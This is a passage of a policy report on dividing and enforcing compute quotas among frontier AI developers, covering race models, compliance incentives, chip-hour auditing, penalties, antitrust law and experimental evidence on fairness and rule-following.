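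The Institute for Progress estimated, according to ChinaTalk, that US labs' 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese labs. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth a little over three months. On that basis, equal awards would eventually cut Alpha's lead over Gamma from about 8 months to 2, and its lead over Beta from about 3 months to nothing. These figures are rough, and applying the estimate to rival companies under a quota is speculative because it comes from comparing two countries.

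*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to worry about small leads. In its model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first advanced AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

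If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team could win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

This is the highest level of safety the leader can maintain without risking being overtaken. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which dividing the industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

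The opposing view is that developers accept restraint more readily when they are on an equal footing. The formula allows for this, because lower enmity also makes the leader safer. If equal quotas halved both the lead and the enmity, safety would stay the same. But a quota rule probably wouldn't reduce enmity that much, and lower enmity can't compensate if the lead disappears.

Equality between developers looks more favorable in more recent models, because these let developers respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust how fast they advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, but two tied firms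 can both pause and wait for safety research.

This restraint depends on the risk of disaster. Both firms race when the risk is low, and they might race or pace when it is intermediate. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. In this model, the danger depends on the most capable system, so racing by the firm that's behind adds no risk until it catches up. Unequal firms therefore aren't necessarily more dangerous than equal ones.

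The two models also differ on openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to a quota agreement, in which developers would report their compute regularly and could respond to each other.

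Models of competition between states also reach different conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, finds that two nearly equal states tend to race. If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other keeps going. A mutual pause becomes stable once both states fear a catastrophe enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues more optimistically that states mainly face a problem of trust, and that mutual restraint is preferable and achievable.

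The one experiment somewhat supports the idea that lagging behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Among 338 participants, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and so did those whose opponent had just chosen it.

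This evidence is weak. The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, and they found the effect of race position in exploratory analysis. After two safe choices, that effect was barely significant in one version of their full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The participants also played for themselves, with no boards or investors to answer to.

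This evidence is too weak to decide between equal and proportional quotas. But it does suggest that any rule removing the leader's advantage should come with compulsory safety testing, because a developer that can't use more compute may skimp on safety to get ahead.

### When does keeping the agreement pay?

A developer's own quota also affects whether it gains by staying in the agreement. A standard model of repeated cooperation compares three payoffs per period, such as a year:

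- R is what the developer gets while everyone complies.
- T is what it gets in the period when it breaks the agreement and the others still comply.
- P is what it gets in every later period, after the others respond by abandoning the agreement for good.

T is larger than R, and R is normally larger than P. The developer's patience, δ, is the value it places today on a payoff of 1 in the next period. δ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if the developer doubts that the agreement will last.

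Complying forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − δ). Breaking the agreement is worth T now and P in every later period, or T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With T = 10, P = 2 and R = 6, the developer needs a patience of at least 0.5 to comply. If a smaller quota cuts R to 4, the threshold rises to 0.75. A developer with a patience of 0.6 would comply in the first case, because complying is worth 15 and breaking the agreement is worth 13. In the second case, complying is worth only 10 and breaking the agreement is still worth 13, so the developer would break it.

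Alpha could be in this position if equal awards cut its quota from 240 to 150. Under equal losses, Gamma's quota is zero. If that makes its R zero too, its threshold is 1.25, which no amount of patience can reach. An agreement holds only if every member stays above its own threshold, so the most stable division may give extra compute to whichever developer is most tempted to leave, whether or not that developer deserves it.

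A developer with a small quota may still comply if it fears an uncontrolled race, because that fear lowers P, the payoff it expects after the agreement collapses. If R, its payoff from complying, is 4, lowering P to −6 cuts the threshold for compliance from 0.75 to 0.375. Fines and faster detection can also help by reducing T, the payoff from cheating.

Alpha's managers might consider 150 perfectly fair and still calculate that breaking the agreement would leave Alpha better off. So if developers with small quotas turned out to cheat more, that alone wouldn't show that they felt unfairly treated. To distinguish resentment from self-interest, researchers would have to compare developers that have the same quota and the same prospects outside the agreement, but whose rivals got different shares or whose quotas were set by different procedures.

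## How would quotas and testing duties be enforced?

A quota restrains a developer only if someone can measure its compute use and penalize overuse. The evidence on how this might work consists of designs published in 2026, laws written for other purposes, and calculations using invented numbers.

### Counting chips and recording their work

Enforcement would start with counting chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it. Chips are also physical objects, so an auditor can compare a developer's inventory with sales records, rental contracts and the electricity its data centres draw.

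Every later percentage depends on the count of the developer's total compute. Lifland divides the auditor's task into confirming that the compute the auditor can see did what the developer claims and confirming that there is no other compute. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 units of compute and uses 150 of them, or 15%, for capabilities R&D. If it has another 100 units that the auditor doesn't know about, all doing capabilities R&D, the true share is 250 out of 1,100, or about 23%.

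Larsen and Dean want each developer to keep a database that accounts for every chip-hour. For a research job, the entry would include the person responsible, the code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Without those links, an auditor might not be able to trace an experiment that an agent launched back to the project it served. For customer traffic, the entry would show the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the developer later trains on it. The database would include the conversation only if the customer's terms allow the developer to keep it.

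The developer then converts everything to H100-equivalents and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort it into capabilities and non-capabilities work. This step requires the most judgement because much research serves both safety and capabilities. To avoid some of these judgements, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from any compute they count as safety research. A developer that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its rivals. However, developers might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with about 5% of compute and raise the figure to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

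### Publishing the totals

Larsen and Dean suggest that developers could publish their totals every two weeks, along with their chip-conversion ratios, their methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Some arithmetic shows what such a sample can catch. If a fraction q of the supposedly non-capabilities compute is really capabilities work, the chance that a sample of n projects includes at least one mislabelled project is roughly

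chance = 1 − (1 − q)^n

A sample of 30 projects has a 45% chance of including at least one mislabelled project if 2% of all projects are mislabelled, 79% if 5% are, and 96% if 10% are. Readers must also recognise the mislabelling from the project's description. If they would spot only half of such projects, the chance of finding one when 5% are mislabelled falls from 79% to 53%. The sample is therefore a good check on widespread mislabelling but can easily miss small amounts.

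Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves to avoid signing something false.

### Independent audit and the 6% estimate

A third-party auditor would verify each disclosure. Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version of their scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give developers strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is an untested estimate for a stricter system than any developer is known to have.

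How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Under a 15% cap, an error of six percentage points of total compute would mean that a developer reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% over its limit. To be sure that no developer exceeded 15%, a regulator would have to set the limit at 9%, and honest developers would lose six percentage points of their allowance. An error of 6% of the reported amount would be much less serious, because the true figure would be below 16%.

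The main weakness in enforcement is that developers can hide or misclassify compute. Larsen and Dean worry that executives might lie, that staff might mislead their own leadership, and that classifications might drift in a convenient direction without anyone intending to deceive.

The AI Futures Project mentions several possible auditors, including a government agency, staff from rival companies, and private firms certified by the government, much as governments approve the bodies that accredit colleges. Rivals would know what to look for, but they would also see trade secrets. The project thinks interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify how much compute goes to customers, if the penalties were harsh enough. AI systems could also do some of the checking, and an auditor could limit the risk of leaks by shutting them down and wiping their memory afterwards.

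Testing duties are easier to verify when they apply to public release, because everyone can see whether a developer released a model without the required test. Rules on internal use are much harder to verify. Lifland explains that auditors verifying a waiting period before internal use have to check that no internal job is running the restricted model and that a model supposedly serving customers isn't doing research for the developer.

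### Cloud providers as a second source

When a developer rents chips, its cloud provider also has records of how many chips it supplied, for how long and who paid. Suppose a developer reports 500 units in total, but its own data centres account for 200 and its cloud providers billed it for 340. It then has 40 units to explain. A provider usually can't tell what the chips were doing without reading its customer's data, so its records help to check the total but not the classification.

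Cloud providers could also enforce a quota directly by refusing to sell more compute to a developer that has used up its share. That would take effect much faster than a fine.

US export controls already give data-centre operators a similar role. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator can also need a licence before it starts using chips it already has to serve such a customer. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia is requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. These controls depend mainly on who the customer is. A quota would also require providers to add up each customer's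 use across the industry, which no provider can do alone.

Providers also have conflicts of interest. Google rents out chips and trains frontier models. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. A provider that cut off a customer it had invested in would lose rental income and reduce the value of its own investment. The law would probably have to require providers to report, with penalties for false records. Even then, their records wouldn't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

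### Four ways to organise enforcement

The same log and the same audit can have very different consequences, depending on who is in charge.

| Regime | Who detects a breach | Who decides | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pledge | The developer's staff, auditors it hires, whistleblowers and the press | The developer's own board | Bad publicity and lost goodwill |
| Contract or industry body | An auditor appointed by the members | Arbitrators or a committee | Loss of a deposit, suspension or expulsion |
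| National regulation | Auditors and officials with a legal right to records | A regulator, with appeal to the courts | Fines, orders and refusal of approval |
| International agreement | Inspectors, monitoring equipment and intelligence agencies | A joint body, or each state for itself | Trade restrictions, or other states abandoning their own limits |

The White House accord is a voluntary pledge. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, internal teams that check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces any remedies. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so if a signatory's board does nothing, the other signatories cannot compel it to act.

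Pledges can also depend on what rivals do. Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A false public promise might still lead to a case before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Such a case would be about deceiving the public rather than using too much compute.

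A contract can add fines, but these only work up to a point because a member can leave instead of paying. If leaving would cost a developer $0.5 billion in goodwill, it has no reason to pay the other members a fine of $1.5 billion. If it would also forfeit a $1 billion deposit held by a neutral third party, leaving would cost as much as the fine, so it might pay. A large deposit strengthens enforcement but makes developers less willing to join.

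National regulation is the only one of the four under which a developer can't refuse the audit or resign. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced in July covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that those developers would have to publish risk plans, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. A revised version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, Lau and colleagues report. Auditors would probably need some of the same records to check a compute quota.

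In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi complained that the July version gave enforcement to a single Under Secretary of Commerce and permanently overrode state laws on the same subject. Nobody else could step in if that official chose not to act. The November revision would partly address this by letting more protective state laws survive. In a later commentary, thezvi also doubts that required risk reports would be hard to game, and argues that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one.

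A compute quota may be harder to abuse than a rule based on risk assessments. The AI Futures Project argues that when the same numerical limit applies to every developer, a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes, and a bribe to overlook a breach is easier to expose.

States have no regulator above them to appeal to, and each must assume that the other government might help its companies cheat. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for this situation. Taps on the network record data passing between chips, and a separate computing environment checks it and produces a disclosure in a format agreed beforehand. The inspecting side needs to know that the disclosure is accurate, and the inspected side that nothing else leaks out. Neither has to trust any digital part of the system, because security comes from repeating computations,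 cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment.

This equipment isn't ready for routine use. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US build a fully verifiable data centre, fund verification research and develop ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a crisis came before such preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is doing.

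### Penalties in current law

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

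American state penalties are far smaller than those in the AI Act. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as a developer's failure to report an incident or follow its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of these laws contains a compute quota.

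SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which is why Larsen and Dean would put their disclosures in those frameworks first. A developer that promised accurate compute accounts in its framework and then published false ones could face a penalty. But California's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, while the maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

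### When is a penalty large enough?

A developer that cares only about expected costs and benefits complies when

G ≤ p × F + m

G is what the developer would gain by breaking the rule, p is the probability that it is caught and punished, F is the penalty, and m is any value it places on complying for other reasons, such as keeping its word or supporting a scheme it considers fair.

Suppose exceeding its quota would earn a developer $2 billion, the chance of detection is 50%, and the fine is 3% of its $50 billion turnover, or $1.5 billion. The expected fine is then 0.5 × $1.5 billion = $0.75 billion, so the developer complies only if m is at least the remaining $1.25 billion. If m is zero, the developer wouldn't comply even if detection were certain, because the fine is smaller than the gain. With m at zero and a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $4 billion, or 8% of turnover.

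With California's maximum of $1 million for one violation, the expected fine would be $0.5 million, or 0.025% of the gain. Under such a law, compliance depends almost entirely on m. Later experiments and cases from regulated industries indicate roughly how large m can be.

Delay weakens a fine further. If the developer expects to pay four years later and discounts future costs by 15% a year, an expected fine of $0.75 billion is equivalent to about $0.43 billion today. AI companies in a close race may discount the future even more heavily.

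The hardest number to estimate is G, the developer's gain from a violation. A little extra compute might be worth no more than its rental price, or it might put a developer ahead of its rivals for years. If the developer's managers believe that winning the race is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, no realistic fine will deter them. Enforcement then has to reduce the gain, by stopping the work early or preventing the developer from using the resulting model.

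In a 2021 privacy case, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. A regulator with the legal power to do so could likewise forbid a developer to use or sell a model trained with compute beyond its quota. That would take away much of the commercial gain, although it wouldn't erase what the researchers had learned.

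### Warnings, repayment and loss of quota

If audits can be wrong by several percent, a heavy fine for every apparent breach would sometimes punish an honest developer. Graduated sanctions start small and grow with the size and frequency of breaches. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them to be common in communities that had long shared pastures, forests or irrigation water successfully. Those communities were much smaller and closer-knit than the AI industry, so graduated sanctions are worth trying but may not work there.

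For compute, the steps might be:

1. For an excess within the audit's margin of error, the developer explains the figures and corrects its records.
2. For a larger excess, it repays the compute from next year's quota.
3. For a deliberate or repeated breach, it also pays a fine and loses part of its future quota.
4. For persistent cheating, the regulator stops the developer's capabilities R&D or withholds approval for its next release.

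The EU emissions market has long fined companies that don't hand over enough allowances to cover their emissions. The fine is €100 for each tonne not covered, adjusted for inflation, and the company still has to hand over the missing allowances the following year. Even a rich company therefore can't pay the fine instead of obtaining allowances. Authorities also publish the names of companies that break the rule.

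Applied to compute, if Alpha had a quota of 240 and used 270, its next quota would fall by 30. But in a race, compute may be worth more now than later. Suppose an extra unit is worth $10 million to Alpha this year and $6 million next year, and the auditor catches half of all breaches. If Alpha has to repay k units for each excess unit, repayment alone deters it when

0.5 × k × 6 ≥ 10

So k must be at least 3.3, and Alpha would have to repay 100 units for the 30 it took. If detection were certain, a repayment rate of about 1.7 would be enough. Better audits allow much milder penalties, which is especially useful in a voluntary agreement, because a developer facing the loss of 100 units might leave.

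Regulators should probably cancel forfeited quota instead of giving it to the other developers. Otherwise Beta would gain whenever Alpha lost a case, and would have a reason to make weak accusations. Cancelling it also keeps total use over the two years within the combined caps, as long as the forfeited quota is at least as large as the earlier excess.

### Why an agreed quota may be illegal

If Alpha, Beta and Gamma agreed on quotas among themselves, they could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat some kinds, including plain agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"). Holland & Knight warns that if a court put a pacing agreement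 in this category, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly but each set its own pace.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, claiming that cheap engineering work would endanger the public. The Court held that the association couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers could argue that their case differs because of the scale of the danger, but the risk would be considerable. For antitrust violations, companies face criminal fines of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. At least one lawsuit already alleges that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress,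 according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

The safest solution is for Congress to impose the quotas, or to authorise a regulator to do so. Developers would then be obeying a law instead of agreeing with each other, and US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation. Short of that, there are several partial forms of protection:

- Under the Defense Production Act, the president can authorise voluntary agreements between companies to meet certain threats to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Whether a compute quota would qualify is untested.
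- Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and those that notify the government face only single damages. But a quota restricts research instead of pooling it.
- In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue.

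Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for sharing threat information. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about output, release timing or the pace of development, which a quota would govern.

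*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects they want to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient for safety coordination but offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern.

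Most of the antitrust specialists on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow AI, but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of frontier models. The agencies are revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

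The antitrust exemption that got furthest in Congress is narrow. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. As described, the Banks–Schiff proposal wouldn't protect an agreement on compute shares, and no US waiver for such an agreement is known to be in force as of early December 2026.

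EU law is stricter in some ways and more flexible in others. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements between companies that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely fits a compute quota. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The agreement held back a technology that would have benefited the public, whereas a compute quota would aim to protect the public. Still, the case shows that the Commission is willing to treat an agreement to restrain technical progress as a cartel.

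Under EU competition law, any agreement, even one that seriously restricts competition, is lawful in principle if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and doesn't eliminate competition. Developers would have to prove all four conditions, and could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they got it wrong.

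EU enforcers also don't need to find a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in discussing pricing software, that concerted practices or an exchange of information can be enough. This could affect verified disclosures, because disclosing each company's research compute every two weeks would reveal a lot about its plans to rivals. Developers could reduce the risk by giving detailed figures only to the auditor and publishing broader totals after a delay, though the public would then have less to check.

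## Do experiments show that fairness increases compliance?

Laboratory experiments provide fairly good evidence that people follow a rule more readily when they have agreed on it or voted for it. The evidence that people cheat less when they think their shares are fair is much weaker. These experiments are relevant to m, the term in the deterrence condition for the value a developer places on complying apart from avoiding the penalty. The experimenter sets both the gain from cheating and the expected penalty. If people still comply when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, that suggests m is positive, although confusion or a dislike of risk could also explain it.

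How fair the shares are, whether people had a say in the rule, and whether anyone punishes violations can each affect compliance, so these influences need to be separated. Participants in the main experiments were students who took home about $15 to $25 each.

### Refusing an offer and breaking a rule

The best-known evidence that people will give up money to resist unfairness comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum such as $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders typically reject about half of all offers below 20% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept $1.

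Rejected offers in the ultimatum game don't show that a developer with an unfairly small quota would cheat. A responder who rejects $1 never agreed to anything, acts openly and gives up money to punish the proposer, which shows that resentment can outweigh self-interest. A developer that secretly exceeds its quota breaks a rule it has already accepted and profits from doing so, so self-interest alone could explain the cheating.

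The ultimatum game is a better guide to whether developers would refuse to sign an agreement or openly leave it. Gamma might well reject a quota of zero under equal losses, even if joining had some other benefit, but we can't infer from that whether it would falsify its accounts after signing.

### What people consider a fair division

*Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations* (Reuben and Riedl, 2013) asked 225 students in Amsterdam, as neutral outsiders, how much each member of a three-person group should contribute to a joint project. Each point contributed gave every member half a point, so the group received 1.5 points in total but the contributor lost half a point.

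Sixty-four students answered a version of the questionnaire in which one member started with 40 points and the other two with 20 each. Giving up points for the group resembles giving up compute under a cap, so the answers roughly correspond to the rules for dividing a cut. The table shows the answers to questions in which one member gave less than the maximum.

| Fair contributions | Corresponding quota rule | Share of answers |
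| --- | --- | --- |
| The same percentage from everyone | Proportional | 36% |
| Whatever leaves everyone with the same amount | Equal awards | 26% |
| The same amount from everyone | Equal losses | 12% |
| The maximum from everyone | None | 2% |
| Something else | None | 24% |

The proportional rule was the most common answer but fell far short of a majority. When all three members started with 20 points, 74% of answers favoured equal contributions, so equal division seems fairly uncontroversial among equals. When the richer member had 40 points but could contribute only 20 of them, equal contributions became the most common answer at 32%, and proportional ones fell to 24%.

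In *Dividing Justly in Bargaining Problems with Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2006), people judging a claims problem from the outside preferred the proportional rule. But when participants bargained over real money, their agreements were closest to equal awards, perhaps because a bargainer with a small claim could block a deal as easily as one with a large claim. Developers may therefore not negotiate the rule that outsiders consider fair.

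How the inequality arose also matters. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020), about 2,000 Americans and Norwegians decided whether to redistribute money between two workers. People in both countries accepted much more inequality when the more productive worker had earned the money than when a lottery had decided who got it.

Reuben and Riedl assigned the unequal starting points at random, so their results may understate support for letting people keep what they have earned. The experiments suggest that proportional quotas will seem fairer to people who think Alpha earned its 600 than to people who attribute it to luck or racing, so a dispute over quotas would also be about how the claims arose.

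### Did people keep to the shares they thought fair?

Reuben and Riedl then had 210 other students play the game for ten rounds, and the students earned €13.83 on average. When participants couldn't punish each other, their contributions fell over time in every kind of group. In groups where one member had 40 points and could contribute them all, that member gave only about 4 per round in the second half of the game, and the others gave about 5 of their 20.

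In other groups, after seeing everyone's contributions, a member could pay one point to punish someone else by taking three points from them. The member with 40 points now gave 28.3 on average and the others gave 15.4 each, which is close to proportional to what they had. When the richer member could give no more than 20, all three members gave about 15.5.

Punishment explains much of this pattern. In groups that rarely reached the maximum, poorer members punished the richer one for giving less than about twice as much as they did, and the richer member punished them for giving less than about half of his or her own contribution. Both sides therefore enforced nearly the same rule, even though chance had decided who was rich.

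That agreement broke down when the members had equal points but one of them benefited 50% more from the project. Each side then tended to enforce a rule that favoured itself, and punishment raised contributions less. AI developers differ both in compute and in how much they would gain from a slowdown, so they may have more trouble agreeing on a rule than people who differ only in wealth.

People's ideas of fairness seem to have influenced which shares they enforced, but people didn't keep to those shares when nobody could punish. Punishment also cost so much that Reuben and Riedl found no significant increase in earnings. Because the groups developed their own shares, the experiment can't show whether people obey a fair rule more than an unfair one.

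Tavoni and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of inequality in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*. Each of 240 students started with €40 and played in a group of six. If the group contributed €120 over ten rounds, its members kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing that money. To create inequality, the experimenters made half the members of some groups contribute €4 in each of the first three rounds while the other half contributed nothing.

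Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few groups. When members could announce pledges, seven equal groups and six unequal groups succeeded, which is weak evidence that communication can make up for much of the harm from inequality. No one had accepted a quota, so the groups that missed the target hadn't breached one.

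In *The Impact of Burden Sharing Rules on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2012), players who benefited unequally from a public good each proposed a minimum total contribution. The lowest proposal applied to everyone, and a fixed rule divided it among them. Such rules raised earnings compared with purely voluntary contributions. When players with high and low benefits instead set separate minimums, the low-benefit players gave as much as under a rule that equalised earnings, but the high-benefit players did not coordinate well.

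This is good evidence that a burden-sharing rule can make people willing to commit to more, but the experiment couldn't test cheating because players couldn't go below the minimum.

### Talking, voting and penalties

A game in which players share a resource they can overuse is closer to sharing a compute cap. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared three arrangements in such a game: talking, fining each other, and talking once before being able to fine each other. In the high-stakes version, groups of eight that could neither talk nor fine earned 21% of the possible gains from the resource. Groups that could fine but not talk earned 37%, or 9% after subtracting the fines and the fees for imposing them.

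Groups that talked once and then chose to have fines earned 93% of the possible gains, or 90% after the costs of fining. Those that talked but decided against fines earned 56%. The groups that chose fines needed few of them because most members kept to what they had agreed.

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, studied fines too small to make free-riding unprofitable, like the $1.5 billion fine that couldn't deter a $2 billion violation. Imposing such a fine did not achieve compliance, but compliance was much higher when participants had chosen the fine themselves. Voting for the fine also made them expect more cooperation from others. Tyran and Feld reported in an earlier version of the paper that severe fines deterred free-riding almost completely, so having a say matters most when penalties are weak.

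Imposed fines can increase compliance, however. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) describes an experiment in which participants could also punish each other. Small legal fines partly replaced this peer punishment, but compliance still rose and enforcement cost less.

People who vote for a fine may already be more cooperative, which makes it hard to compare chosen rules with imposed ones. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated this selection effect from the effect of voting. They put 276 Brown University students in groups of four to play a cooperation game in changing pairs. The students earned $24.68 on average. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, worth $1. A player who defected while the other cooperated got 60 points.

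After ten rounds, everyone voted on a fine that would reduce those 60 points to 48. The computer then selected at random which groups' votes to follow. If it ignored a group's vote, it determined at random whether to impose the fine. In the next round, 72% of participants cooperated in groups whose vote had brought in the fine, compared with 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it.

Supporters of the fine made up 76% of the groups that chose it but only 52% of the groups on which the computer imposed it. But because everyone had voted, Dal Bó and colleagues could compare people who had voted the same way:

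| Participant's own vote | Cooperation when the group chose the fine | Cooperation when the computer imposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Adopting the fine by vote increased cooperation by 24 percentage points among its supporters but had no initial effect on its opponents. Opponents then cooperated more for a few rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but this effect later disappeared.

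A reanalysis with a different method found a smaller overall effect. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, used a larger set of sessions from the same project and weighted supporters and opponents by their shares of all voters. In groups that chose the fine, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated. Supporters were 53% of all voters, so the weighted rate is

0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 40% = about 61%

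The rate under an imposed fine was 48%, so the effect of voting was about 13 percentage points (p = 0.04). The unweighted difference was 22 points, so selection accounted for about 40% of it. The p-value rises to 0.07 when only part of the data is used, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2019 with 216 students at the University of York, who added up numbers for 20 minutes. Some groups voted on whether to receive a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer, while a computer chose for the others. Voting had no significant effect on how many sums people got right. Each person's pay depended only on their own work, and Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that voting may matter only when people's best choice depends on what others do.

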